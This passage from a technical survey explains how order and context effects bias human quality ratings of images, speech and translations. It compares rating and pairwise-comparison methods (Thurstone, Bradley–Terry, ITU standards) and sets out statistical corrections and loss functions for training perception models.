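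These two effects nearly cancel, though. A face that was one point more attractive received a rating about 1.09 points higher, which raised the next rating by 1.09 × 0.21, or 0.23. The direct effect of the face's attractiveness lowered the next rating by the same amount, so on balance the previous face's attractiveness made no difference. The next rating depended on whether the rater had scored the previous face above or below its standard value. A passing generous mood would produce the same numbers without any comparison between faces.

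Other experiments in the series suggest that mood is not the whole explanation. When faces alternated with ringtones, the pull towards the last answer remained, but the push from the last item disappeared. A mood that affected both kinds of item should have produced both effects, so a habit of staying near the last number fits better. Speaking the rating aloud instead of pressing a key reduced the pull from 0.21 to 0.16, a borderline reliable difference, so repeated hand movements may explain a small part of it. The experiments compared different groups of female students, and the changes between them are small.

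A habit of repeating numbers can't be the whole explanation either. Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg (2016), in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, mixed male and female faces at random. Ratings leaned towards the previous face only when both faces were of the same sex, whereas an effect of habit should appear regardless of sex. The effect also grew as the presentation time increased from 56 to 250 milliseconds, which suggests that it is perceptual. *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* reports that ratings of unfamiliar faces still leaned towards the previous face when a sliding bar without numbers replaced the number keys.

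The direction of the effect can depend on whether people see two items as the same kind of thing. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* describes a study in which judges' scores for gymnasts showed assimilation when the judges believed successive gymnasts came from the same country, and contrast when they believed the countries differed.

The next item is a useful control because raters can't be influenced by an item they haven't seen yet. In the first experiment of *Love at second sight*, 16 students judged faces as attractive or not. Their judgements depended on the previous face and the one before that, but not on the next one. The same check would be valuable for the Yelp data. If the apparent contrast there comes partly from the arithmetic, a person's current rating should also appear to contrast with their next one.

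### Which effects average out

Suppose an item deserves a 3, and three things disturb its rating. Each rater's random error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The preceding items typically shift a rating by 0.2 points, up or down. The rest of the set lowers every rating of this item by 0.5 points. The table shows how much error each source leaves in the average rating. The eight-rater case matches the 187-system speech test, in which eight people heard each recording.

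| Source of error | 1 rater | 8 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' own random error | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Order effect, a different random order for each rater | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Order effect, the same order for every rater | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Set effect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When each rater sees the items in a separate random order, an item follows a good neighbour for some raters and a poor one for others, so the shifts shrink as fast as the raters' own errors. The last two rows don't change, because all raters share the same neighbour or the same set.

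The translation scores show this effect with a fixed order. Mathur and colleagues found that, with one worker per sentence, sentences scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring sentence than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap by only a third, to 0.12. Some of the gap may be chance, because with only 1,200 sentences, those that followed good ones could have been slightly better.

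A fixed order distorts the score of a whole translation system less than the scores of its individual sentences. The system's sentences are scattered through the sessions, so some follow good sentences and others follow poor ones, and the errors largely cancel. A model trained on single items learns from the individual scores, which remain wrong.

Randomizing the order of items doesn't completely remove an order effect, because the effect's average need not be zero. Suppose that every rating shifts by b times the quality of the previous item. Over many random orders, the previous item's quality averages about M, the mean quality of the session's items. Every item's rating therefore shifts by about b × M on average, and the ranking within the session stays the same. But if b is −0.1 and M is 2.5 in one session and 4.0 in another, the same recording will score 0.15 points lower in the session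 with better items, so the order effect within sessions produces a small set effect between them.

This can't explain most of what Cooper and Yamagishi found, because it would lower every system's score by the same small amount. In their tests, the weakest systems lost a point or more and the best lost nothing. Those drops must come mainly from how listeners spread the scale over the range of quality they hear.

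## Collecting ratings or comparisons

Adding raters doesn't remove an influence that they all share, so how researchers ask for the judgements matters a lot. There are four main methods. In single-item rating, a person grades one item, often from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). In rating beside a reference, the person also gets the original item, before compression or other damage, and grades either the damage or both versions. In forced choice, the person must pick the better of two items, even if they seem equal. In best–worst choice, the person picks the best and the worst of several items, often four.

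Best–worst choice yields several comparisons per screen. If a rater picks A as the best of four items and D as the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. These two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C undecided.

Someone rating one item at a time can compare it only with what they remember, including the previous item. The other three methods provide at least some of what the rater compares an item with.

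### Practice items, anchors and order

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes standards that many laboratories follow. *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500, is its current standard for television. The eight methods in it include single ratings, ratings with a reference and comparisons of pairs, but not best–worst choice.

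The ITU recommends first showing observers training pictures, which aren't part of the test, so they know the range and type of faults to expect. The first session then starts with about five practice judgements, and each later session with about three, none of which count. Without these, observers would have nothing to compare the first items in a session with.

Anchors are items at the extremes of quality. The ITU warns that most methods are sensitive to the range and mix of items. It advises experimenters to cover the full range or at least add some extreme items, which they can either point out as the extremes or hide among the others. In Parducci's theory, anchors would fix the range part of a rating but not the frequency part, because the mix of items between the anchors could still vary. The ITU also advises against treating most scores as absolute.

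Items should appear in random order and, for single ratings, preferably in a different order for each observer. If everyone has to see the same order, experimenters can show the whole set three times in different orders, discard the first round and average the other two. This takes 45 seconds per item instead of 23, but ITU reports that it reduces a "strong dependence" on order. In comparisons, each item should come first as often as second.

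The 2026 edition of ITU's video standard P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, replaced a 2023 edition whose methods already ranged from single ratings to pair comparison. For telephone speech, where the main standard is P.800, ITU's *Practical procedures for subjective testing* (2011) lists training, order and test context among the factors experimenters should control.

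Comparisons can also show set effects. ITU describes an experiment in which four laboratories tested three methods on compressed television pictures, once among mostly mild faults and once among mostly severe ones. People judged the same picture lower when most of the others were mildly damaged and higher when most were badly damaged. The effect was strongest when people graded the damage against a known reference, but it also appeared when they compared pictures. It did not appear with the third method, in which people graded both the original and the processed version without knowing which was which, and the researchers took the difference between the two grades. One likely reason is that a shift in both grades cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

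### Turning choices into a scale

A forced choice yields only a winner. In 1927, Thurstone showed how to turn many choices into distances. He combined his idea of varying impressions, which the boundary models of identification also use, with the assumption that people pick the item with the better impression. If the impressions of A and B are centred on a and b and both have standard deviation σ, then

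P(A beats B) = Φ[ (a − b) / (σ√2) ]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because the errors in both impressions affect the choice. This version, with equal and independent noise for every item, is Thurstone's Case V.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar formula in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Solving for the gap gives a − b = ln[P / (1 − P)]. If 75% of people prefer A, the odds are three to one and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. The table shows how the gap grows with the preference. The last two columns scale both models so that a 75% preference gives a gap of 1.

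| Share preferring A | Bradley–Terry gap | Bradley–Terry, 75% = 1 | Thurstone, 75% = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.18 | 3.45 |

The models differ noticeably only when nearly everyone agrees. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, use Thurstone's model but regard the choice of model as a matter of preference.

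Both models assume that all the items lie on one line, and the data can contradict this. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C about 90% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, a single line doesn't describe the preferences. This can happen with items that differ in several ways, because people may look at sharpness in one pair and colour in another.

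The estimates are also rough when there are few comparisons. If 15 of 20 people prefer A to B, the estimated gap is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.52. Halving that error takes 80 people in total.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every score leaves all the differences, and so all the predicted choices, unchanged. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore set the score of the first item, such as the undamaged original, to zero. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) instead make the scores add up to zero in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*

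Comparisons alone don't show whether an item is good enough. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which examines ways of evaluating computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor method compared with a very poor one. The poor method would win most of the comparisons but still be poor. Likewise, if every recording in a collection got worse by the same amount, comparisons among them would not reveal it. Including an item of known quality solves this problem, and an item shared between two collections can link their scales.

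### Choosing which pairs to show

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 items and 499,500 for 1,000. If 20 people judged every pair in the larger set, they would make almost ten million choices.

Most of those choices would add little information. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that a choice gives about the gap between two items is proportional to P × (1 − P). This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one item wins 99% of the time, so about 25 choices between such unequal items give as much information as one choice between equal items. If everyone prefers the same item, the model's estimate of the gap is infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore advise experimenters to compare items of fairly similar quality.

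Adaptive methods find such pairs during the experiment. A sorting algorithm uses a person's earlier choices to decide which pair to show next. Sorting n items takes roughly n × log₂ n comparisons, or about 10,000 for 1,000 items, which is 2% of all the pairs. It also concentrates the comparisons on items that are close in quality. The University of Cambridge's *Assessing image quality* also mentions the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which matches players with similar scores, and active sampling, in which a program looks for the most informative next pair.

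Sorting skips pairs by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, A would beat C, but choices between similar items are often circular. Comparing only neighbours also lets errors build up. If each gap between neighbouring items has a standard error of 0.5, the gap between the first and the tenth has a standard error of 1.5. Errors build up in much the same way when a rater judges each item only against the one before it. The comparisons must also connect all the items. Shah and colleagues could not build a scale from their data on people's ages because the comparisons fell into separate groups.

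Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to collect ratings first. Participants in *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023) rated how pleasant patterns of ultrasound felt, then compared only patterns whose ratings were less than two points apart. The comparisons separated patterns that had received the same rating. Most scores changed by less than two points after the comparisons, but this is weak evidence that the ratings were right, because the procedure left out the comparisons most likely to overturn them.

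### Four ways to judge images

Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, tested four methods on the same pictures. They took ten photographs and made three versions of each with JPEG 2000 compression and three with a sharpening filter. Seventeen observers used each rating method and eleven used each comparison method, and everyone repeated the task three times on different days.

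One group rated single pictures on a five-point scale. Another saw a picture and its original in succession and rated both. A third chose the better of two pictures, and a fourth did the same but also marked on a continuous scale how much better it was. A sorting algorithm selected the pairs for the last two groups.

The table shows how many judgements each method typically needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two levels of compression. It also shows how many photographs 80% of observers could finish in half an hour, counting repeats.

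| Method | Judgements needed, larger difference | Judgements needed, smaller difference | Photographs in 30 minutes, 5 versions each | Photographs in 30 minutes, 11 versions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 38 | 66 | 37 | 20 |
| Rating with the original | 27 | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| Forced choice | 26 | 29 | 80 | 31 |
| Choice plus size of difference | 26 | 48 | 52 | 18 |

Forced choice was reliably more sensitive than both rating methods. Showing raters the original picture gave them no reliable advantage over all the tests, although it looks helpful in the table, and it roughly halved the number of pictures they could finish. Marking the size of the difference took longer than a plain choice and had no detectable benefit.

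The advantage of forced choices varied a lot from picture to picture. In one photograph of a woman, detecting the difference between two compression levels would take 276 single ratings but 30 forced choices. In a sailing photograph, it would take over 2,000 judgements with either method, so the difference was practically invisible.

Forced choice was faster partly because raters had to look at each picture for three seconds, while people making a forced choice could answer at once. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested mostly small differences, and they caution that single ratings might do better when the differences are larger. The advantage they found for forced choice was already much smaller than in an earlier study, which had reported a fourfold reduction in the spread of scores.

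### Comparing against scoring in seven tasks

Shah and colleagues ran a broader test with online workers. In each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They turned the numbers into choices by picking the higher-numbered of two consecutive items, and counted a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors when choosing | Errors when scoring | Time to choose | Time to score |
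|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising lines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

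The last two tasks had no right answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between people. Choosing was faster and more accurate in every task, although it was only two points more accurate for the advertising lines. If people compared two items by first scoring each one, choosing would not be more accurate, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other way.

The times are for whole tasks, so they don't show how much each second of work reveals about the items. A choice shows only which item is larger, while a number also gives some idea of how far apart the items are. To see which approach gives better final estimates, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five people from each group and calculated scores from their answers, using the three tasks that had right answers and suitable data.

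Comparisons gave a better order than scoring in all three tasks, but they did not always reduce the squared error. For city distances, they roughly halved it, from 0.330 to 0.168. For piano notes, they reduced it only slightly, from 0.508 to 0.444, and it varied by about 0.3 from one draw to the next. For spelling, the two methods were effectively tied, at 0.350 for scoring and 0.358 for comparisons.

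Low error in single choices doesn't settle whether to collect ratings or comparisons, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose people compared two items by silently scoring each and subtracting. For closely matched items, Thurstone's model then implies that researchers need about 57% more choices than ratings to get equally precise scores, because a choice doesn't record the size of the difference. With equal numbers of answers, comparisons give more precise scores only if seeing the items together cuts the noise in the judged difference by more than a fifth. If people choose the better item 95% of the time, the noise has to fall by more than half.

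Shah and colleagues derive general bounds and find that the threshold does not depend on the number of items or answers. Before choosing a method, they recommend measuring the noise in both with a small pilot on items whose true values are known.

### What the 2005 tone experiment can justify

Two of these works cite Stewart and colleagues' paper introducing the relative judgement model. Shah and colleagues cite it for the idea that comparisons are "easier or faster for humans to make", and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk cite it for much the same claim. The paper contrasts good discrimination with poor identification, but it doesn't time comparisons against ratings, so it supports "easier" better than "faster".

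The students' answers went in the wrong direction on only 1.2% of trials, but the tones were at least 6% apart, about ten times the smallest change that a listener can usually detect. This low error rate is therefore not a strong reason to ask people only about direction. Comparing ten widely spaced tones would put them in the right order but give poor estimates of the gaps between them. Estimating the gaps well requires comparisons that people often get wrong.

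Naming a tone also gave the experimenters more information than a choice between two tones could. The students transmitted 1.26 to 1.52 bits per answer, while a choice between two items carries at most 1 bit. Without feedback, which is closer to an ordinary rating, listeners in Ward and Lockhead's loudness experiment still transmitted 0.95 bits. Putting ten tones in order by comparing pairs takes at least 22 choices, even if every choice is correct.

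The theory gives a good reason to prefer a plain choice to a graded difference. In the relative judgement model, most of the error enters when a person turns a difference into a number of steps, and people did badly when they had to report the size of a jump between lines. Mantiuk and colleagues also found that marking the size of a difference added nothing to a plain choice. Showing two items together should also help, because the experimenter then decides what a person compares each item with. Only experiments like those of Shah and colleagues can show whether comparisons would make a whole data set cheaper or more accurate.

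*Comparative Separation* (2026) makes a similar leap in claiming that Thurstone's law established that people compare more reliably than they rate. The law is a model for converting choices into distances. It assumes a certain amount of noise in those choices and doesn't test whether ratings are noisier.

### Recent studies

High agreement between people comparing items can also be misleading. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two captions fitted a picture better. Two judges agreed on 95% of the pairs on average, and the majority choice always matched the established ratings. But in many pairs the captions differed widely in quality, which made them easy to judge, and easy pairs are the least useful for building a scale.

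Standards bodies are moving towards comparisons for pictures that are all of high quality. ISO/IEC (2026), a standard for compressed images, uses triplets, in which observers judge two versions of a picture beside the original. It includes trap questions to catch careless observers and uses Thurstone's Case V to turn the answers into a scale.

Some researchers now collect judgements from AI models instead of people. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), models either scored 4,897 items from 1 to 7 or compared them in pairs, and the researchers measured how often the resulting order agreed with human ratings. A panel of five models making comparisons beat direct scoring by a single model by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points, though part of that gain may come from using five judges. When the same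 model did both, comparison was ahead by 1.6 to 4.0 points for GPT-5.4 and by 0.04 to 4.2 points for Gemini-3.5-Flash. The Gemini result shows that the advantage of comparing can almost disappear even with the same judge and the same material, but the study provides little evidence about human memory for the previous item.

### When ratings are the better choice

Ratings are hard to avoid when items appear only once. Wang and Pananjady note that judges at a figure-skating competition can't call back earlier skaters, so pairwise comparison doesn't fit the task.

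Ratings also suit large collections whose items differ widely in quality, because each item needs a few grades and doesn't have to be compared with other items. *To Rate or Not To Rate* recommends ratings for comparing more than three methods, since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. Mantiuk and colleagues' timings suggest that this limit is too low if a sorting algorithm chooses the pairs. Even with eleven versions of each picture, their observers got through pictures faster with forced choice than with single ratings.

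Ratings can also fail in large datasets. The LIVE image database, a standard collection of pictures with quality scores, was rated in seven sessions, each covering a single type of damage. According to Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, this made each session easier for the raters but gave each its own scale. To put the scores on a common scale, the creators had to run extra experiments in which people re-rated a sample of pictures from all seven sessions.

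## Correcting ratings after they are collected

Collecting more ratings repaired the seven separate scales in the LIVE database. Analysts who can't collect more have to correct the ratings they have, and every such correction depends on an assumption about how the raters produced those ratings.

### Strict, lenient and careless raters

The most common model of a rater is

rating = item's quality + rater's bias + rater's noise

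A rater's bias is the constant amount by which they score above or below the others. *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) traces the model with this bias term to a 2014 publication. A 2015 extension added a separate noise term for each item, so raters can disagree more about some items than others.

Suppose a strict rater gives item P a 2 and item Q a 3, while a lenient rater gives Q a 4 and item R a 4. The averages for P, Q and R are 2, 3.5 and 4. The ITU's standard P.913 estimates bias by subtracting each item's average from its ratings and then averaging the differences for each rater. This gives −0.25 for the strict rater and +0.25 for the lenient one. These estimates are half a point apart, but the raters differed by one point on Q, the only item they both scored. The method underestimates the gap because P and R were each scored by only one rater, so their averages already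 include that rater's bias.

Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, repeat the calculation with the corrected averages until the results stop changing. Without the weights described below, the biases in this example become −0.5 and +0.5, and the items score 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5, so R scores no higher than Q. If every rater had scored every item, subtracting the biases would not have changed the simple averages, because the biases add up to zero.

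Li and colleagues also estimate how noisy each rater is and weight each rater's scores by 1 divided by that rater's noise variance. A rater whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 counts four times as much as one with 1.0. The weighting replaces a rule in the ITU's BT.500 standard, under which analysts discard all the scores of a rater whose scores are too often far from the others'. Li and colleagues found that when there were many careless raters, the rule removed only some of them.

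The model has no term for order, so any order effect that all the raters share becomes part of the items' estimated quality.

### Standardising each rater's scores

A simpler correction converts each rating into a z-score:

z = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Standardising each rater's scores puts them on a common scale by adjusting for how strict the rater is and how much of the scale they use. *QoNext* (2025), a study of people's experience with AI models, standardised 15,768 ratings from more than 70 people this way and then converted them back to a scale of 1 to 5.

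*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) explains that giving every rater the same mean makes sense if all of them deserve equal trust, since harsh raters would otherwise dominate the averages. But when experts score translations by marking errors, a harsh rater may have found more of the real errors, so one alternative gives more weight to raters who mark more errors.

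Standardising also assumes that the raters saw items of similar quality. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) examines what happens when this assumption fails at WMT, a yearly machine translation competition in which people score translations from 0 to 100. A translated sentence that scores 50 in three different sets can get three different standardised scores, because each one depends on the other scores in its set.

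| Scores in the set | z-score of the 50 |
|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

If the raters were equally strict and the sets differed in quality, the z-score removes a real difference and gives a sentence a higher score for appearing among poor ones. The correction then makes a sentence's score depend on the others in its set, even if the raters' judgements did not.

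Knowles tested this by removing the human translations from the data and recalculating the rankings of the machine systems, which should have stayed in the same order. The order changed in 4 of the 21 rankings where nearly every annotator had scored sentences from every system. It changed in 18 of the 25 rankings where annotators had scored longer passages and therefore saw only some of the systems. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places.

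Removing data also makes rankings less certain, so Knowles ran a second test that kept the human translations but lowered their scores. The same 25 rankings were again less stable than the rest. In Chinese-to-English translation in 2020, one system lost its clear lead as the human translations' scores fell.

Knowles suggests a calibration set, a group of items that every annotator scores. Analysts would calculate each annotator's mean and standard deviation on this set and use them to adjust the rest of that person's scores. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined such sets from the 2022 competition and found that annotators used the scale very differently even when they scored the same translations, so there are real differences between raters to correct. Knowles points out that annotators may still use the scale differently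 when the other items are better or worse than the calibration set.

### Undoing the influence of the previous item

Suppose a rating is 0.9 of the item's own value plus 0.1 of the previous item's value, and three items have true values of 2, 8 and 5. The second rating is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2, or 7.4. The third is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8, or 5.3. An analyst who knows the first value and the weight can work forwards through the session:

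value = (rating − 0.1 × previous value) / 0.9

This gives (7.4 − 0.2) / 0.9 = 8 and then (5.3 − 0.8) / 0.9 = 5. The first value matters less as the session goes on. If the analyst wrongly takes it to be 5 instead of 2, the next two values come out as 7.67 and 5.04.

The weight matters more, because the analyst uses it again at every step. The table shows the results for several assumed weights.

| Assumed weight | Second value (true value 8) | Third value (true value 5) |
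|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 7.40 | 5.30 |
| 0.05 | 7.68 | 5.17 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 8.75 | 4.44 |
| −0.1 | 6.91 | 5.45 |

A correction weight that is too small removes only part of the error, while one twice the true size leaves larger errors than no correction. Correcting for contrast when the ratings show assimilation also leaves larger errors than no correction, with either weight. An analyst can't safely borrow a weight from another study because the effects measured in rating data differ in size and even direction between tasks.

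The weight can't be estimated from the ratings in a single order either, because each row of the table fits the ratings 7.4 and 5.3 perfectly. But if other raters see the same 8 after an item worth 9, they will rate it 8.1. The rating rises by 0.7 when the previous item's value rises by 7, so the weight is 0.1. Using different random orders therefore makes it possible to estimate an order effect, as well as helping to average it out.

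Real ratings also contain noise, which the correction amplifies because it divides by 0.9 and carries errors forward. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for the items' values and 0.8 for each rater's noise. Even with the correct weight, the correction raises the average squared error of a single rating from 0.66 to 0.80. If eight raters rate the items in the same order and the analyst averages their ratings, the error is 0.10 with or without the correction. With 32 such raters, the correction reduces it from 0.04 to 0.025. So a full correction of a small order effect is worthwhile only after averaging has removed most of the noise.

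Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, correct ratings by inferring the series of hidden sensations behind them. They use a conditional random field, a statistical model that estimates the whole hidden series together, with constraints based on theories of relative judgement. In two experiments, people estimated lengths that the researchers knew, and the corrections reduced the error in people's judgements by more than 20%.

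This shows that people's errors are regular enough to predict and partly remove. Photographs and voices have no right answers, so using the method on them would require some items with trusted scores, or raters who saw the same items in different orders. Even then, the gain might not be the same.

### Reconstructing a ranking from relative scores

Wang and Pananjady correct a different kind of order effect, which arises because raters don't yet know the range of items when they score the first ones. In their model, a rater places each item only among the items seen so far. If the item at position t has rank r among them, counting from the worst, its score is

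score = r / (t + 1) + noise

Their experiment with five circles shows how this works. Many workers gave the last circle a lower score than the first, although the last was larger. Without noise, the model gives these scores.

| Position | Circle | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | Third smallest | 2 of 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | Fourth smallest | 3 of 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
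| 4 | Largest | 4 of 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | Second smallest | 2 of 5 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The raw scores put the last circle below the first. The algorithm instead finds the rank that best explains each score at the position where it occurred. A score of 0.33 at position 5 means second from the bottom, so the algorithm inserts the last circle just above the first, which gives the correct order. Without noise, it always recovers the true ranking.

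Real raters start with some expectations, so Wang and Pananjady add imaginary earlier items to represent those expectations. With five such items, the first real item can receive six different scores, from 1/7 to 6/7, instead of always getting 1/2. The more imaginary items there are, the less the algorithm changes the ranking.

They tested the algorithm on their own data. When workers saw the five circles in every possible order, the raw scores ranked the circles well and the algorithm overcorrected, especially with few imaginary items. The algorithm did better than the raw scores on the order in the table. It also did better when workers saw ten circles with the large ones at the end, but only with five or ten imaginary items. With none, its errors were still large.

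The first of these tests is closest to a normal rating project, where items come in random order, and in that test the correction made the results worse. The researchers designed the other two sequences to bring out the effect. Analysts would also need known rankings to choose the number of imaginary items. Wang and Pananjady suggest that two raters who saw the same sequence might be enough, but they leave that method to future work. They recommend using the algorithm to flag cases for review, not to replace the scores. The algorithm also produces only an order, so it can't supply the distances between items that a mean opinion score is meant to give.

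### Shifts that a whole session shares

Suppose three recordings in one session receive average ratings of 2, 3 and 4. The same ratings would result either if the recordings' true qualities were 2, 3 and 4 and the raters were accurate on average, or if the true qualities were 3, 4 and 5 and every rater was a point too harsh because an earlier recording was superb.

Li and colleagues show that, in their model, adding any constant to every item's quality and subtracting it from every rater's bias leaves the fit unchanged. They therefore assume that the biases average zero, which means assuming that the raters share no bias. Extra raters or repeat sessions with the same raters don't help, because a set effect depends on the items rather than the rater.

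Detecting a shift in a session's ratings therefore requires information from outside that session. If researchers assign items to sessions at random, they can assume that average quality is about the same in each. With 50 items per session and a standard deviation of 1 point between items, the averages of two sessions would typically differ by about 0.2 points by chance, so a difference of a full point would suggest a shift in how raters used the scale. The assumption fails when sessions contain different kinds of material, as in the LIVE database.

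A more direct connection is to show some of the same items in both sessions. Suppose two shared recordings average 2 and 4 in session A but 3 and 4.5 in session B. The line through these points is

score on A's scale = 1.33 × score in B − 2

so a recording that got 4.2 in session B would have got about 3.6 in session A. One shared item could have revealed a shift, but not that session B also squeezed the scale. Shared items are ratings too, with errors of their own. If each shared item's average has a standard error of 0.2 in each session, the shift estimated from one item has a standard error of 0.28, and from eight items 0.1.

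The method assumes that a single line describes how ratings change between sessions for all items. In Cooper and Yamagishi's speech tests, the best systems kept their scores while the weakest lost a point or more, so shared items chosen only from the best systems would have shown no shift. The shared items need to cover the whole range of quality, and a curve may fit better than a line if the mix of items in the middle differs between sessions.

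### Putting ratings and comparisons on one scale

Comparisons between items from different sessions can also provide the link, because a person who judges two items side by side does so in one context. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, estimate a single set of quality scores from both kinds of data. They use Thurstone's model for the comparisons and assume that a rating m relates to quality q by a straight line:

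q = a × m + b + noise

On the quality scale, the noise in the ratings is proportional to c, so c measures how noisy the ratings are relative to the comparisons. Fitting the model means finding the qualities and the values of a, b and c that make all the ratings and choices most probable. When two items are one unit apart on the resulting scale, 75% of people would choose the better one.

The value of c was 1.5 for 60 compressed videos and 1.24 for the TID2013 collection of more than 3,000 images, so in both cases people's ratings were noisier than their comparisons. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement in a small pilot, then using comparisons if c is above 1 and ratings if it is below. This rule doesn't account for any difference in how long the two kinds of judgement take, which they measured separately.

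Ratings and comparisons can also fill each other's gaps. For example, adding ratings to Shah and colleagues' comparisons of people's ages connected groups that were otherwise separate. The straight line fit less well for the most damaged TID2013 images, where comparisons showed a greater loss of quality than ratings did.

Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* to join four image collections with 4,159 images in total. Each collection had its own a, b and c. Twenty people made 6,000 new comparisons, both within and between collections, whereas TID2013 alone had originally required over 500,000 comparisons.

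To test the result, the researchers held back a fifth of the comparisons between two of the collections at a time. The gaps between scores on the new scale had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with people's choices. An earlier method, which aligned collections using automatic quality formulas, reached 0.56. The researchers also trained a neural network to work out how the collections relate without the new comparisons, which reached a correlation of 0.27 for pairs from different collections.

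Joint scaling corrects shifts between collections only if the ratings within each collection share one scale. If the scale differs between sessions, a single line can't relate all of the collection's ratings to the joint scale, and each session needs its own linking comparisons. Set effects can also influence the comparisons, as the ITU's four-laboratory experiment showed.

### What a dataset has to record

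Most published collections give an average score per item, which is too little for any of these corrections. The table lists what analysts need.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every single rating, before any averaging or standardising | All the corrections |
| A code for each rater that stays the same across sessions | Estimating bias and noise |
| The position of every item, including practice and check items | Estimating and removing order effects |
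| The session, with its date and time | Finding shifts between sessions |
| The full mix of items in each session, including any removed later | Judging set effects and whether standardising is safe |
| Which items or comparisons link the sessions | Putting sessions on one scale |
| The instructions, scale labels and training examples | Checking that two sessions asked for the same judgement |
| The screen or headphones and the viewing or listening conditions | Separating changes in raters from changes in what they saw or heard |

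Missing records have already caused problems. Knowles found that in part of the WMT data, the code labelled as the worker's identified a batch of sentences, so the official scoring standardised each batch as if a different person had rated it. Some of the 2019 data also lacked the check items described in the competition's report, so the true mix of items is unclear. Mikhailiuk and colleagues had no information about the screens people used to judge the ordinary images, so they had to assume a typical brightness.

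## Training perception models on human ratings

An engineer can train a perception model to reproduce each item's average rating, the spread of its ratings, or only how items compare with one another. Training minimizes the loss, a formula that turns the model's mistakes into a number. The choice of loss partly determines which context effects the model learns.

### One pair of photographs and two kinds of loss

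The simplest method is regression, which trains the model to predict each rating by minimizing the squared error. Suppose two photographs deserve 3.0 and 4.0, but raters marked both half a point too low because the session also contained many superb pictures. The table compares two models against those ratings.

| | Photo A | Photo B | Total squared error | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
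| Deserved score | 3.0 | 4.0 | – | – |
| Ratings in the session | 2.5 | 3.5 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Model 1 is right about both photographs, while model 2 halves the gap between them. Regression still gives model 2 a loss four times smaller, and further training would pull model 1's scores down to match the harsh session. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MR-IQA*, show that the squared error always splits into two parts. For two items,

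total squared error = (error in the gap)² / 2 + 2 × (average error)²

The second part is the shift that all the scores share. A loss that uses only the gap leaves this part out, so it would be lower for model 1.

A ranking loss compares items in pairs. You, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*, first use Thurstone's formula to turn two average ratings and their spreads into the chance that one image beats the other. If the ratings of each photograph have a standard deviation of 0.8, B beats A with a probability of 0.81. The model's own predictions give a second probability, Q, and the loss is

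1 − √(P × Q) − √((1 − P) × (1 − Q))

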